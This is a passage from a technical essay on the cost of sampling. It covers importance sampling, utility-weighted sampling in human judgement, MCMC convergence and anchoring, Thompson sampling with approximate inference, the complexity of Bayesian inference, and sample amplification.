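The number of samples needed grows quickly when the target and proposal differ slightly in many dimensions. Suppose both are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d dimensions, and the proposal is centered at 0 and the target at 1 in every dimension. In one dimension, the log weight of a draw x is x − 1/2. Draws from the target have a mean of 1, so their average log weight is 1/2. The dimensions are independent, so their log weights add, and D = d/2.

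| Dimensions (d) | D | exp(D) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 148 |
| 20 | 10 | 22,000 |
| 40 | 20 | 490 million |

With exact samples, the number of dimensions would make no difference to the error of a simple average or an estimated probability.

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The log weight in this example typically varies by √d around its mean, so at d = 40 the theorem allows for figures several hundred times larger or smaller. A different measure, the χ²-divergence, gives larger figures. Sanz-Alonso and Wang show that many more than exp(d) draws are always sufficient here, or far more than 22,000 at d = 10. This guarantee covers the average squared error, which extremely rare draws with huge weights can dominate. Their proof that so many draws are also necessary relies on an assumption that fails in this example.

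Too few draws can also produce a wrong estimate that looks reliable. With 1,000 draws at d = 40, the average weight should be 1 but will usually be below 0.01, because the sample lacks the rare draws with large weights. The variance calculated from the same sample leaves them out too, so Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using it to judge whether an estimate has converged.

For a rare event they use a stricter standard, which requires the ratio of the estimate to the true probability to be close to 1. D is then the divergence of the target, restricted to cases where the event happens, from the proposal. With plain sampling, exp(D) is 1 divided by the event's probability. For the flood that is 612, and the proposal with unreliable pumps reduces exp(D) to 3.

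*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition that settles the range around exp(D) that the original theorem left open. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) studied events that happen only when random noise is unusually large. The standard method finds the most likely way for the event to happen and centres the proposal there. They proved that its relative error still grows as the noise shrinks and the event becomes rarer. If the variance of the noise falls by a factor of 100, the same precision takes ten times as many draws.

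A shifted bell curve has the wrong shape for a proposal because most cases in which the event happens lie just past the event's boundary, while the bell curve puts many draws short of the boundary and many others too far beyond it. If the proposal instead follows the boundary's curve and falls off exponentially past it, a bounded number of draws is enough however rare the event becomes. Li, Reimann and colleagues tested their samplers on events with probabilities as low as 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. But the method needs a smooth boundary and a single most likely way for the event to happen. If the event can happen in another important way that the proposal covers poorly, importance sampling can do worse than plain sampling.

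### Utility-weighted sampling

Lieder and colleagues suggest that people use something like importance sampling when they imagine what might happen. In their model, called utility-weighted sampling, an outcome comes to mind with a probability proportional to

probability × |utility|

where utility measures how much better or worse off the outcome would leave the person. In Russian roulette, death then comes to mind first more than 99.99% of the time, so one sample does the work of 51. One sample is also almost certain to include a one-in-a-million disaster with a utility of minus one billion.

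The rule works for smaller stakes too. Suppose someone can choose between $1 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of winning $99 and a 90% chance of losing $1. The gamble is worth $9 on average. Two plain samples include a win only 19% of the time, so someone relying on them would usually turn the gamble down. Lieder and colleagues calculate that two utility-weighted samples lead to the right choice 84% of the time.

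Sampling extreme outcomes more often biases the judgement when there are few samples. Full importance sampling uses weights to correct for the extra attention to extremes, but the weights have no effect on a single sample, because a weighted average of one sample is just that sample. A player who imagines one fatal game puts the value of playing at minus one billion, when it is really about minus 167 million. The player is right not to play, but the estimate is six times too pessimistic. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of samples.

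The derivation has a gap. Lieder and colleagues chose their rule because it minimises the variance of the estimate. They justify ignoring the bias by saying that it becomes unimportant as the number of samples grows, but the theory is meant for small numbers of samples. *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making: A Rational Metacognitive Account* (2018) describes a revised rule that favours extreme outcomes less strongly when there are few samples and approaches the original rule as the number grows.

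It is also unclear how a mind could favour extreme outcomes before it had thought of them. Lieder and colleagues answer that people form stronger memories of extreme experiences and so recall them more easily later. This would help someone who has had a car accident, but not someone who has no such experience to recall.

For evidence, they asked people how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. The 78 people who passed the attention checks tended to overestimate the more extreme events by more, with a rank correlation of 0.46. They overestimated murders by a factor of about 160 and slightly underestimated headaches. But the extreme events were also rarer, and people tend to overestimate small numbers anyway.

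Experiments by Madan, Ludvig and Spetch avoid this problem. Participants repeatedly opened doors that paid one of two equally likely amounts, and afterwards the more extreme amount tended to come to mind first and to seem more frequent. Guo, Simonsen and colleagues still found this kind of bias in choices made up to seven days after people had learned about the options (*People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays*).

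When outcomes are both rare and extreme, however, rarity matters more. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) had 250 students choose repeatedly between two doors and see the outcomes of both. Some chose between losing 4 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 40. After plenty of practice, they gambled 79% of the time. In a comparable choice where the rare bad outcome was only a zero, students gambled 91% of the time. The extreme loss therefore got some extra attention, but not enough to offset its rarity. Utility-weighted sampling predicts that people would gamble about half the time, because a 10% chance of ending up 36 points worse off and a 90% chance of ending up 4 points better off would come to mind equally often.

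A more direct test is to have people say what they imagine. In *Probability, but not utility, influences repeated mental simulations of risky events*, Li, Falbén and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people to imagine drawing numbered slips from a bag and to call out each number for four minutes. Each number stood for points won, points lost or nothing. For 27 of the 28, a model in which these payoffs had no effect fitted better than utility-weighted sampling. *Does Outcome Utility Bias the Mental Simulations of Risky Events?* later reported four experiments with 206 people, and again most participants showed no bias. A minority imagined good outcomes too often, and this optimism was more common when the money was more prominent. *Mental Sampling in Preferential Choice*, however, found that people called out rare outcomes too often, though not in their first responses.

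The experiment with numbered slips used stakes of a penny per point, so it is weak evidence about how people imagine a fatal accident. But it counts against utility-weighted sampling as a general account of how people imagine risks, since the model is supposed to apply to small gambles too.

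## What one accurate sample costs to compute

Importance sampling needs a proposal distribution that resembles the target, and for a problem with many variables there may be no known proposal that does. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from any guess and repeatedly makes small changes to it, by a rule that makes the guesses eventually follow the target distribution. This may take a great many steps, and the samples don't always show whether they have reached the target distribution.

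### The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm

The best-known MCMC method, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, works as follows:

1. Start with any hypothesis.
2. Propose a random change to it.
3. Divide the probability of the new hypothesis by the probability of the old one.
4. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the new hypothesis. If it is less than 1, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay.
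5. Record the current hypothesis, even if it hasn't changed, and return to step 2.

Gershman and Beck write the ratio in step 3 as

P(D | new) × P(new) / (P(D | old) × P(old))

To get the two posterior probabilities, one would have to divide both the top and the bottom by P(D), the sum over every hypothesis that makes Bayes' rule expensive. But P(D) is the same for both hypotheses, so it cancels, and the algorithm never needs it. (If a change is more likely to be proposed in one direction than in the other, the ratio needs an extra factor to correct for that.)

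In the dark-sky example, likelihood times prior is 0.84 × 0.25 = 0.21 for rain and 0.12 × 0.75 = 0.09 for dry. At each step, the program proposes rain or dry with equal probability. From dry, it always accepts a proposal of rain, so it moves with probability 0.5. From rain, it accepts a proposal of dry with probability 0.09/0.21, or 3/7, so it moves with probability 3/14.

These rules produce rain 70% of the time in the long run because, at that rate, the chain moves from rain to dry as often as from dry to rain. Moves from rain to dry make up 0.7 × 3/14 = 15% of all steps, and moves from dry to rain make up 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%.

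Gibbs sampling is a special case for problems with several variables. It redraws one variable at a time from that variable's distribution given the current values of the others, and it never rejects a proposal.

### Burn-in, mixing time and autocorrelation

A chain that starts at dry takes a few steps to forget where it started:

| Steps | Probability that the chain is at rain | Total variation distance from the target |
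|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.643 | 0.057 |
| 3 | 0.684 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.695 | 0.005 |

Programs usually discard these early steps, which are called the burn-in. The mixing time is the number of steps a chain needs to come within a set distance of its target. Here each step multiplies the distance by 2/7, so the mixing time for a distance of 0.01 is four steps.

Even after burn-in, successive steps resemble each other, which is called autocorrelation. In the rain chain, the correlation between one step and the next, r, is also 2/7. If the correlation falls to r² after two steps, r³ after three and so on, the variance of an average over N steps is the variance for N independent samples multiplied by

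1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r)/(1 − r)

A long chain of N steps is therefore worth about

effective sample size = N(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent samples. For the rain chain, 100 steps are worth about 56.

A chain that proposes switches less often needs many more steps. If the program proposes a switch on only 7% of steps, r rises to 0.9. The chain then needs 41 steps to come within 0.01 of the target, and the next 190 steps are equivalent to only 10 independent samples. Burn-in happens only once, but autocorrelation increases the number of steps needed for every effectively independent sample after it.

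### A chain stuck in one peak

Suppose a lost phone is at home with probability 0.4995, at the office with probability 0.4995, and on the road between them with probability 0.001. A chain that can move only one place at a time has to pass through the road to get between home and the office. At each step it proposes a move in either direction with equal probability, and it stays put if there is no place in that direction.

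From home, the chain proposes the road half the time and accepts with probability 0.001/0.4995, so it leaves home on only about one step in 1,000. Once on the road, it is as likely to turn back as to go on, so it takes 2,000 steps on average to reach the office. A run of 100 steps from home has a 95% chance of never getting there, in which case the samples will make it look almost certain that the phone is at home.

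The value of r is 0.999, so each independent sample takes about 2,000 steps. But a program won't detect this if it estimates r from a run that never left its starting state, because the samples don't vary.

A proposal that jumps straight from home to the office would solve the problem, but the programmer must already know where the peaks are. Another option, described by Gershman and Beck, is to flatten the target distribution by raising its probabilities to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. With T = 2, the chain accepts a move from home to the road 4.5% of the time instead of 0.2%. But the samples then follow the flattened distribution, so the program has to lower the temperature again or correct for the flattening.

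### How long to run a chain

The number of steps a chain needs depends on the problem. To come within 0.01 of the target, the two rain chains need 4 and 41 steps, and the phone chain needs about 3,900. Current advice is therefore more about how to check a chain than how long to run it. The developers of Stan recommend running at least four chains from different starting points and comparing them with a statistic called R-hat, which is close to 1 when the variation between chains is no greater than the variation within each chain. They advise trusting the results fully only if R-hat is below 1.01 and the effective sample size is at least about 100 per chain.

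This check can fail when all the chains start near the same peak. If four phone chains each start at home or at the office with equal probability, there is a 1 in 8 chance that all four start in the same place. They will then probably give similar but wrong results.

### How accurate a sample must be

A chain that stops after finitely many steps draws from a distribution that is slightly wrong. Let e be the total variation distance between that distribution and the target. One can pair each draw from the chain with an exact draw so that the two differ with probability only e. Among k independent draws, the chance that any pair differs is then at most ke. If no pair differs, an agent that uses the chain has exactly the samples it would have had from the target and makes the same decision. So using the chain changes the probability of any decision by at most ke. (The draws must be independent,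 which in practice means separate chains or widely spaced steps.)

With three samples and e = 0.01, the bound is 3 percentage points, but the real effect can be smaller. If the chain draws rain with probability 0.69 instead of 0.7, the majority of three samples is rain 77.1% of the time instead of 78.4%. This lowers the resident's accuracy by half a percentage point, whereas having only three samples already lowers it by 8.6 points.

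Drawing more samples reduces the noise in an estimate but not its bias, so the bias matters more as the number of samples grows. With ten samples from the 0.7 posterior, a bias of 0.01 adds only 0.2% to the typical error, but with 10,000 samples it accounts for most of the error. Making the bias much smaller than the noise wastes effort, because a bias of a tenth of the standard error already raises the typical error by only 0.5%.

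If a chain mixes well, making each sample more accurate takes few extra steps. With r = 0.9, 22 more steps of burn-in cut the bias to a tenth, whereas cutting the noise to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples. For the phone chain, the same reduction in bias takes about 2,300 steps.

The bound limits how often decisions change, but not how much harm those changes do. A sampler that never draws a 1-in-1,000 disaster can still be within 0.001 of the target. An agent that takes ten samples from it will make the same decision as with exact samples at least 99% of the time, but the remaining cases may include those where exact samples would have prevented the disaster.

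### Stopping before the chain converges

Vul and colleagues counted how many exact samples a decision needs, but left out the computation needed to produce each one. In *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) asked how long an agent should spend computing a single sample. In their model, the agent estimates an unknown quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it in Metropolis-Hastings steps. Its loss increases with the size of its final error and with the number of steps.

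The bias shrinks by roughly a constant factor per step, so the first few steps remove most of it. Let the initial bias be M, let each step multiply the bias by r, and let a step cost as much as c units of error. The agent should stop when another step costs more than it saves. Minimising M × rⁱ + c × i over the number of steps i gives

bias at the best stopping point = c / log(1/r)

An agent starts with a value that is 10 units off, and each step removes 20% of the remaining bias but carries a penalty of 0.3 units. The agent should stop after nine steps, with a bias of about 1.3 units. If the penalty were a tenth as large, it should take 19 steps. The bias left at the end doesn't depend on how far off the agent started, because an agent that starts further away takes more steps.

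Lieder and colleagues found that about ten steps or fewer were best over a wide range of costs in simulations that started between one and five standard deviations from the right answer. That is about a hundredth of the number traditionally recommended for MCMC, and statisticians would discard all of those steps as burn-in.

Psychologists have long observed a similar bias in people, called anchoring, in which estimates stay too near a starting value. For example, a person estimating how long Mars takes to orbit the Sun may start from Earth's 365 days and adjust upwards, but not far enough. Lieder and colleagues tested their model on an earlier experiment by Epley and Gilovich, in which 54 people estimated six such quantities, including the freezing point of vodka. Another group gave a range of plausible values for each. In five of the six cases, the average estimate was nearer the anchor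 than the middle of the plausible range.

The model's predicted adjustments had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average adjustments. The model also correctly identified the one quantity for which people had adjusted enough. Fitting a second experiment required a higher penalty per step for people who were also trying to remember eight letters (0.31) than for people who were not (0.18), which makes sense if the extra task slowed their thinking.

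This test has only six data points, and Lieder and colleagues fitted the cost of a step to the same answers that the model then predicted. They assumed that people's beliefs centered on the true value, which people had no obvious way of knowing. They also set the typical size of a proposed adjustment to 10 units for every quantity, whether the unit was a day or a degree. The report of the experiment gave no standard errors, so they could not test the fit statistically.

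Two later experiments by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) provide better evidence because they varied the penalties for time and error directly. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for error was higher, whether they thought of the anchor themselves or the experimenters gave it to them. This supports the idea that people trade accuracy against time, but it doesn't show that they use anything like Metropolis-Hastings, because any method that moves gradually away from a starting point and stops early would produce the same pattern.

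### When small errors accumulate

Small errors can do far more harm when an agent learns from the results of its own choices. In the standard setting, the bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and sees a random reward from the one it chose. Its regret is the total expected reward it has lost by not always choosing the best arm.

In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one sample from its posterior over the arms' average rewards, chooses the arm that is best in that sample, and updates the posterior with the reward. Under standard conditions, one exact sample per round is enough to keep regret over T rounds growing roughly as √T, so the average loss per round falls towards zero. The randomness helps because it makes the agent try arms it is unsure about.

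Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, proved that a small error in every round can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. This can happen in two ways.

Sampling error can cause too much exploration. Even when the posterior probability that one arm is best is close to 1, a sampler with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 can choose the worse arm in about 1% of rounds indefinitely. If the arms' average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, the agent loses about 0.001 per round, and this loss is proportional to the error.

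Too little exploration can be much worse. Suppose the posterior gives the better arm only a 1% chance of being better, and rewards from the worse arm provide no information about which arm is better. A sampler that ignores the 1% never tries the better arm, so the posterior never changes, and the sampler stays within 0.01 of it in total variation in every round. Exact sampling would try the better arm about once in 100 rounds, and the rewards would eventually correct the posterior.

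This is consistent with the ke bound, which guarantees nothing once ke reaches 1. With one sample per round and an error of 0.01, that happens after 100 rounds.

Phan and colleagues also simulated a less contrived case. The arms had average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, but the agent initially favoured the worse one. They compared exact sampling with samplers whose distributions were 4.5 or 0.3 times the correct width. Over 100 rounds, both had higher regret than exact sampling. With the wide sampler, the agent tried the worse arm too often, and with the narrow one it mostly stuck to that arm.

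Occasionally choosing an arm at random can fix the second kind of failure. If the probability of a random choice falls slowly enough, such as 1/t in round t, the agent tries every arm infinitely often, and the posterior settles on the right one. Phan and colleagues proved that, for some measures of error, the average loss then goes to zero even if the sampler's error is a large constant. In their simulations, random choices lowered the narrow sampler's regret but did not help the wide one.

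Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, later studied problems in which the expected reward is a linear function of an option's features. They proved that Thompson sampling keeps its usual growth rate of regret, with a larger constant, if the error stays bounded on two divergences. A bound on only one is not enough. *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) had reached a similar conclusion for a method that uses quantiles of the posterior instead of samples, with a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. Each of the failures above satisfies a bound in one direction but violates it in the other. For example, the sampler that ignores a 1% possibility has an infinite divergence in the direction that penalises missing possibilities.

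Another solution is to shrink the error as data accumulate. This need not require more computation in each round, because a chain can continue from where it stopped. In *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) take one step per new reward. Each step moves the estimate in the direction that makes the reward more probable and adds some random noise, and later steps are smaller. They proved that regret still grows at nearly the best possible rate if the likelihood is smooth and has a single peak of a suitable shape, which excludes problems like the lost phone.

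### Problems with no fast method

For some targets, even one roughly accurate sample is very hard to get. Consider a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses that must all be true, such as "A or B or not C". Suppose a program sets each variable by tossing a fair coin, and the evidence is that every clause is true. The posterior is then uniform over the puzzle's solutions. A sample from any distribution within 0.5 of the posterior is a solution at least half the time, and a proposed solution is easy to check. A fast way to draw such samples would therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

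When each clause has three variables, this puzzle is called 3-SAT, and it is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are easy to verify when given a solution. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have efficient methods, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An efficient method for 3-SAT would give an efficient method for every problem in NP.

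Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains how such puzzles lead to general results about Bayesian networks, which are models where each variable's probabilities depend directly only on certain others, called its parents. Computing the exact posterior probability of a variable in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. In 1993, Dagum and Luby proved that approximating it is NP-hard too. According to the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference*, this holds for any guaranteed absolute error below 0.5. Unless P = NP, then, no efficient method can guarantee a smaller error on every network than always answering 0.5, which is off by at most 0.5.

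In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) used results of this kind to argue against psychologists who said that minds make Bayesian inference feasible by approximating it. Their example is finding the most probable explanation of some evidence, which is NP-hard. Finding an explanation that is nearly as probable is also NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is above a fixed threshold. They conclude that approximation alone doesn't make the task feasible, though minds may still use it.

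The usual reply is that these results concern worst cases, and that a method that fails on some artificial network may work on every network people care about. *Probabilistic Inference* makes this point and notes that real problems often have structure a program can exploit.

Kwisthout and colleagues agree that sampling programs often run fast, and conclude that they must be solving a restricted set of problems. They want modellers to state the restriction. One candidate is a limit on tree-width, which measures how far a network is from a simple branching tree. If the tree-width is small, a program can find the most probable explanation exactly in reasonable time.

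The hardness result applies to networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to 0, according to *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997). Dagum and Luby found a different restriction, which limits the ratio between the highest and lowest probability that each value of a variable can have across all settings of the variable's parents. In the dark-sky example, the largest such ratio is 0.84/0.12 = 7. If the ratios stay moderate as networks grow, a randomised program can approximate posterior probabilities efficiently, according to Huggins. The logic puzzle doesn't meet this condition because a clause has probability 1 under some settings and 0 under others.

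Lieder and colleagues argued that their case for stopping early extends to harder problems, because the error of Metropolis-Hastings also shrinks by a constant factor per step in many of them. But that factor is 0.999 for the lost phone, and in a hard puzzle it can be so close to 1 that no feasible number of steps reduces the error noticeably. Under their formula, an agent should then stop early, even though the bias is still large. That may be the best an agent can do with this method, but the sample is not accurate.

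### Which hardness results still stand

The results of Dagum and Luby, and those that Kwisthout and colleagues cite, show that inference has no efficient general method if P and NP are different. For randomised methods such as MCMC, Dagum and Luby's result depends on the somewhat stronger assumption that randomised programs can't solve every NP problem efficiently either. Most theorists believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved them. P versus NP was still open on 4 November 2026, when the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed it in *Another Step Towards Optiland* on the blog Computational Complexity.

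Other results rely on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every method for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above 0, so each added variable multiplies the work by a fixed factor. In 2010, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag used it to argue that small tree-width is essentially necessary, as well as sufficient, for efficient exact inference. Kwisthout (2015) extended that result to finding the most probable explanation when some variables are neither observed nor part of the explanation.

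In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. OpenAI's method takes about 2^(n log log n/√(log n)) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This method and the one in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also count the solutions. This matters for inference because the probability that all the clauses in the coin-tossing example are true is the number of solutions divided by 2^n.

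The argument that small tree-width is necessary has therefore lost its support, though small tree-width is still sufficient. The NP-hardness results are unaffected, because the new running times still grow faster than any fixed power of n. The refutation also doesn't make sampling any faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

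## Whether a distribution must be learned before it can be sampled

Whether an agent must learn a distribution before sampling from it depends on whether it starts with a definition of the distribution or with samples from it. The clauses of a logic puzzle define its distribution completely, so a program that has them doesn't need to learn it, though it may still be unable to draw a single solution in a reasonable time. A biologist who has caught 5,000 fish in a lake has exact samples that took no computation, but has no formula for producing another one.

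### Starting with a formula or a simulator

An agent that has a formula for the target distribution, correct up to a constant factor, can sample from it without learning anything first. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm can work from the resident's 0.21 for rain and 0.09 for dry, and the only question is how many steps it takes. Sampling takes even less work for an agent with a simulator, because each run is an exact sample from the simulator's distribution, but it takes more work if the agent wants only runs that fit some evidence.

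An agent can sample from a formula without computing P(D), but if it can sample quickly, it can often estimate P(D) quickly too. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani proved in 1986 that, for a large class of problems, an efficient method for approximate sampling can be turned into one for approximate counting, and vice versa. Vigoda (2006) demonstrates this in *Relationship between Counting and Sampling* using matchings, which are ways of pairing up neighbours in a network.

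Suppose four people, A, B, C and D, stand in a row. Neighbours may pair up, but nobody can be in two pairs. There are five possible arrangements: no pairs, AB, BC, CD, or AB and CD together. A program that can draw arrangements uniformly, but doesn't know how many there are, can find out as follows:

1. It draws from all the arrangements and finds that 3/5 of them lack AB.
2. It forbids AB, draws again, and finds that 2/3 of the remaining arrangements lack BC.
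3. It forbids BC as well and finds that 1/2 of what remains lacks CD.

Only the arrangement with no pairs is left. It makes up 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/5 of the total, so there are five arrangements.

This works far better than guessing when the problem is large. In a row of 51 people there are 50 possible pairs, and tossing a coin for each one produces a valid arrangement only about once in 34,000 attempts. The method above instead estimates 50 fractions. None can be below 1/2, because deleting AB from any arrangement that includes it leaves a different valid arrangement without it. Vigoda notes that the number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy grows roughly as the square of the number of possible pairs.

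A program that can count the arrangements can also sample them. Two of the five arrangements include AB, so the program includes AB with probability 2/5 and then repeats the process for the remaining people. If its counts are approximate, it can correct the small errors by rejecting some of the samples.

The equivalence holds for problems that break down into smaller versions of themselves, such as the logic puzzle. If a program could quickly draw solutions nearly uniformly for any such puzzle, it could also estimate how many solutions a puzzle has, and hence P(D). So when the sum in Bayes' rule is hard even to approximate, sampling is not an easy way to avoid it.

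### Turning n draws into n + 1

An agent that has only data from a distribution already has some exact samples. If it needs more, it can estimate the distribution and sample from the estimate, but accurately estimating a distribution over k outcomes takes on the order of k observations. In *Sample Amplification*, Axelrod, Garg and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent could produce extra samples with less data than that.

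An amplification procedure takes n independent draws from an unknown source and outputs a larger set of m points. It is valid if, for every source in the intended class, the output's distribution is within total variation distance 1/3 of the distribution of m genuine draws. Axelrod and colleagues also describe this as a game against a verifier who knows the source exactly and has unlimited computing power, but never sees the original n draws. The verifier must accept genuine sets at least 3/4 of the time. The amplifier wins if every such verifier accepts its sets at least 2/3 of the time.

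Suppose a machine stamps each ticket with one of a million equally likely serial numbers, and the amplifier has no list of those numbers. The verifier would almost certainly detect an invented number, so the amplifier has to copy a ticket it already has. This fails with 100 tickets, because only about 1 in 200 genuine sets of 101 tickets contains a repeat. But a genuine set of 5,000 tickets contains about 12.5 matching pairs, give or take 3.5, so the one extra pair created by copying a ticket and shuffling the set is hard to detect. The total variation distance between the distributions of amplified and genuine sets is about 0.11, although the amplifier's original tickets include at most 0.5% of the serial numbers.

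Repeats become common once the number of draws is well above the square root of the number of outcomes, as in the birthday paradox. Axelrod and colleagues proved that for any source with k outcomes, an amplifier can add on the order of n/√k points to n draws, so it needs about √k draws to add one point. Their procedure samples the extra points according to the frequencies in part of the data and shuffles them into the rest. No procedure can add many more, because the amplifier can't supply values that aren't in its draws, and the verifier would count fewer distinct values than a genuine set of that size would contain.

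### Amplifying a bell curve

Axelrod and colleagues also studied a bell curve in d dimensions with a known shape and an unknown centre. The obvious method is to draw new points around the average of the original points and shuffle them in, but this needs at least about d/log d original points. With fewer, the verifier can tell that the new points are centred on that average and not on the true centre. Below that number, every procedure that returns the original points unchanged fails, so the amplifier has to alter them.

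Axelrod, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *On the Statistical Complexity of Sample Amplification*, give a simpler method, which uses the fact that the average of the draws contains everything they reveal about the centre. The amplifier keeps the average it has and generates a whole new set of n + m points with that average and the right scatter around it. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, the average of n draws has variance 1/n in each dimension, while the average of n + m genuine draws has variance 1/(n + m). That is the only difference between the amplified set and a genuine one. When m is much smaller than n, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is about d/4 × (m/n)², and a standard inequality then gives

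total variation distance ≤ (m/n) × √(d/8)

This stays small as long as m is well below n/√d.

With 1,000 draws in 10,000 dimensions, for example, an amplifier can add five points and keep the total variation distance between the enlarged set and 1,005 real draws to at most 0.18. It can do this with a poor estimate of the source. The estimated centre is off by about 3.2 standard deviations, and a bell curve centred there is at a total variation distance of about 0.89 from the true one.

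Adding a point usually takes about the square root of the number of draws needed for learning, but the 2022 paper gives exceptions in both directions:

| Source | Draws to learn it (order of magnitude) | Draws to add one point |
|---|---|---|
| k possible outcomes | k | √k |
| Bell curve in d dimensions, unknown centre | d | √d |
| d + 1 outcomes, one with a known, fairly high probability t | d | 1/t |
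| Bell curve confined to an unknown d-dimensional subspace | d | d |

If one outcome is known to be common, the amplifier can add another copy of it. The subspace is harder because each of the first d genuine draws points in a new direction, and an amplifier with fewer than d draws has only the directions in its sample. Any point it adds will therefore either contribute no new direction or almost certainly lie outside the subspace, and the verifier can detect both.

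### Why amplified data contain no new information

Amplified points are functions of the original data and some random numbers, so they contain no information about the source beyond what is in the original data. If 100 observed days include no flood, copying some of those days won't produce one. Axelrod and colleagues make the same point with coin tosses. An amplifier can increase a set of tosses by a small constant fraction, but not a hundredfold, because the fraction of heads in the larger set would then be a better estimate of the coin's bias than the original tosses allow. If the verifier also sees the original data, amplification becomes as hard as learning.

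Using amplified points as a fresh test of an idea that came from the same data is also risky. Suppose someone with the 5,000 tickets wants to know the probability that the next serial number will be one they haven't seen. The true answer is about 99.5%, but every amplified ticket is a copy, so the fraction of new numbers among them is zero. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026) point out this problem for this type of question in *Data-Dependent Probability Estimation via Sample Amplification*. The Good–Turing estimator gives the right answer by using the fraction of draws whose value appeared only once, which here is about 4,975 of 5,000, or 99.5%.

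Feldman and colleagues found a general method for estimating the probability of an event that someone chose after seeing the data. For d possible outcomes, it needs about √d draws, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas learning the distribution needs about d. The method requires the rule used to choose the event. It builds an estimate of the distribution through a series of small corrections. For each correction, it generates an amplified set, applies the rule to all but one of the points, and checks the resulting event against the point left out. The estimate can be wrong about most events, provided it is right on average about the events this rule tends to choose. The method guarantees a small average squared error. Guaranteeing that large errors are very rare can take on the order of d draws.

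Amplification matters to physicists because they train generative networks to enlarge sets of simulated events. These networks may gain more than the theorems allow for arbitrary distributions, but only by relying on assumptions about the source, such as that its probabilities vary smoothly. *An information theoretic limit to data amplification* (2024) reports that the size of the original sample still determines the resolution of the amplified data. The apparent gain also depends on what is measured. *Forecasting Generative Amplification* (2025) tested ring-shaped data and found a larger gain for each point's distance from the centre than for a summary based on likelihood ratios. A large gain is hard to check directly, because the comparison set may have to be orders of magnitude larger than the training set, according to *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026).

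### Generators and evaluators

An agent that wants an unlimited supply of samples must learn the distribution, but it may not have to learn the probabilities. In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) distinguish a generator, which turns random bits into samples, from an evaluator, which takes a possible outcome and returns its probability. It can be feasible to learn one but not the other.

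Their first example is a circuit of OR gates. Each gate reads a few random bits and outputs 0 only if all of them are 0, and several gates may read the same bit. Running the circuit is easy, but computing the probability of a particular output can be at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle. But a learner can still reconstruct the circuit from its outputs if each gate has few inputs. How often a gate outputs 0 shows how many inputs it has. For a gate with two inputs, this is a quarter of the time. Two such gates output 0 together in 1/16 of cases if they share no inputs, and in 1/8 if they share one. Comparing more gates in this way reveals the rest of the wiring.

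This is consistent with the link between sampling and counting. To count the arrangements of people in a row, the program also had to sample from the smaller problems in which certain pairs were forbidden. The OR circuit provides samples from only one distribution, and no quick way to sample the cases in which particular gates output 0.

A second example, called Hidden Coin, shows that a learner can reproduce a probability without being able to learn its value. The source picks a large number N, the product of two secret primes. It then outputs random numbers that are squares in arithmetic modulo N with probability r, and non-squares of a particular kind otherwise. Cryptographers assume that nobody can efficiently tell the two apart without knowing the primes, so a learner can't estimate r. But multiplying any of these numbers by a random square produces a new random number of the same type,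 so the learner can store its observations, pick one at random each time and multiply it by a new random square. With about 1/ε² stored observations, the fraction of squares it generates will be within about ε of r. Kearns and colleagues conjecture that no efficient learner can do this with a much smaller memory.

Learning to generate samples from a distribution can be harder than learning to compute their probabilities. Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* describes distributions for which a learner can efficiently find an evaluator but not a generator. Kearns and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), no efficient method can learn to generate every distribution that a small circuit can produce. Xiao's *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* shows that if learning to classify examples is hard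 even for inputs that are easy to sample, then learning to generate is also hard.

### Learning the score

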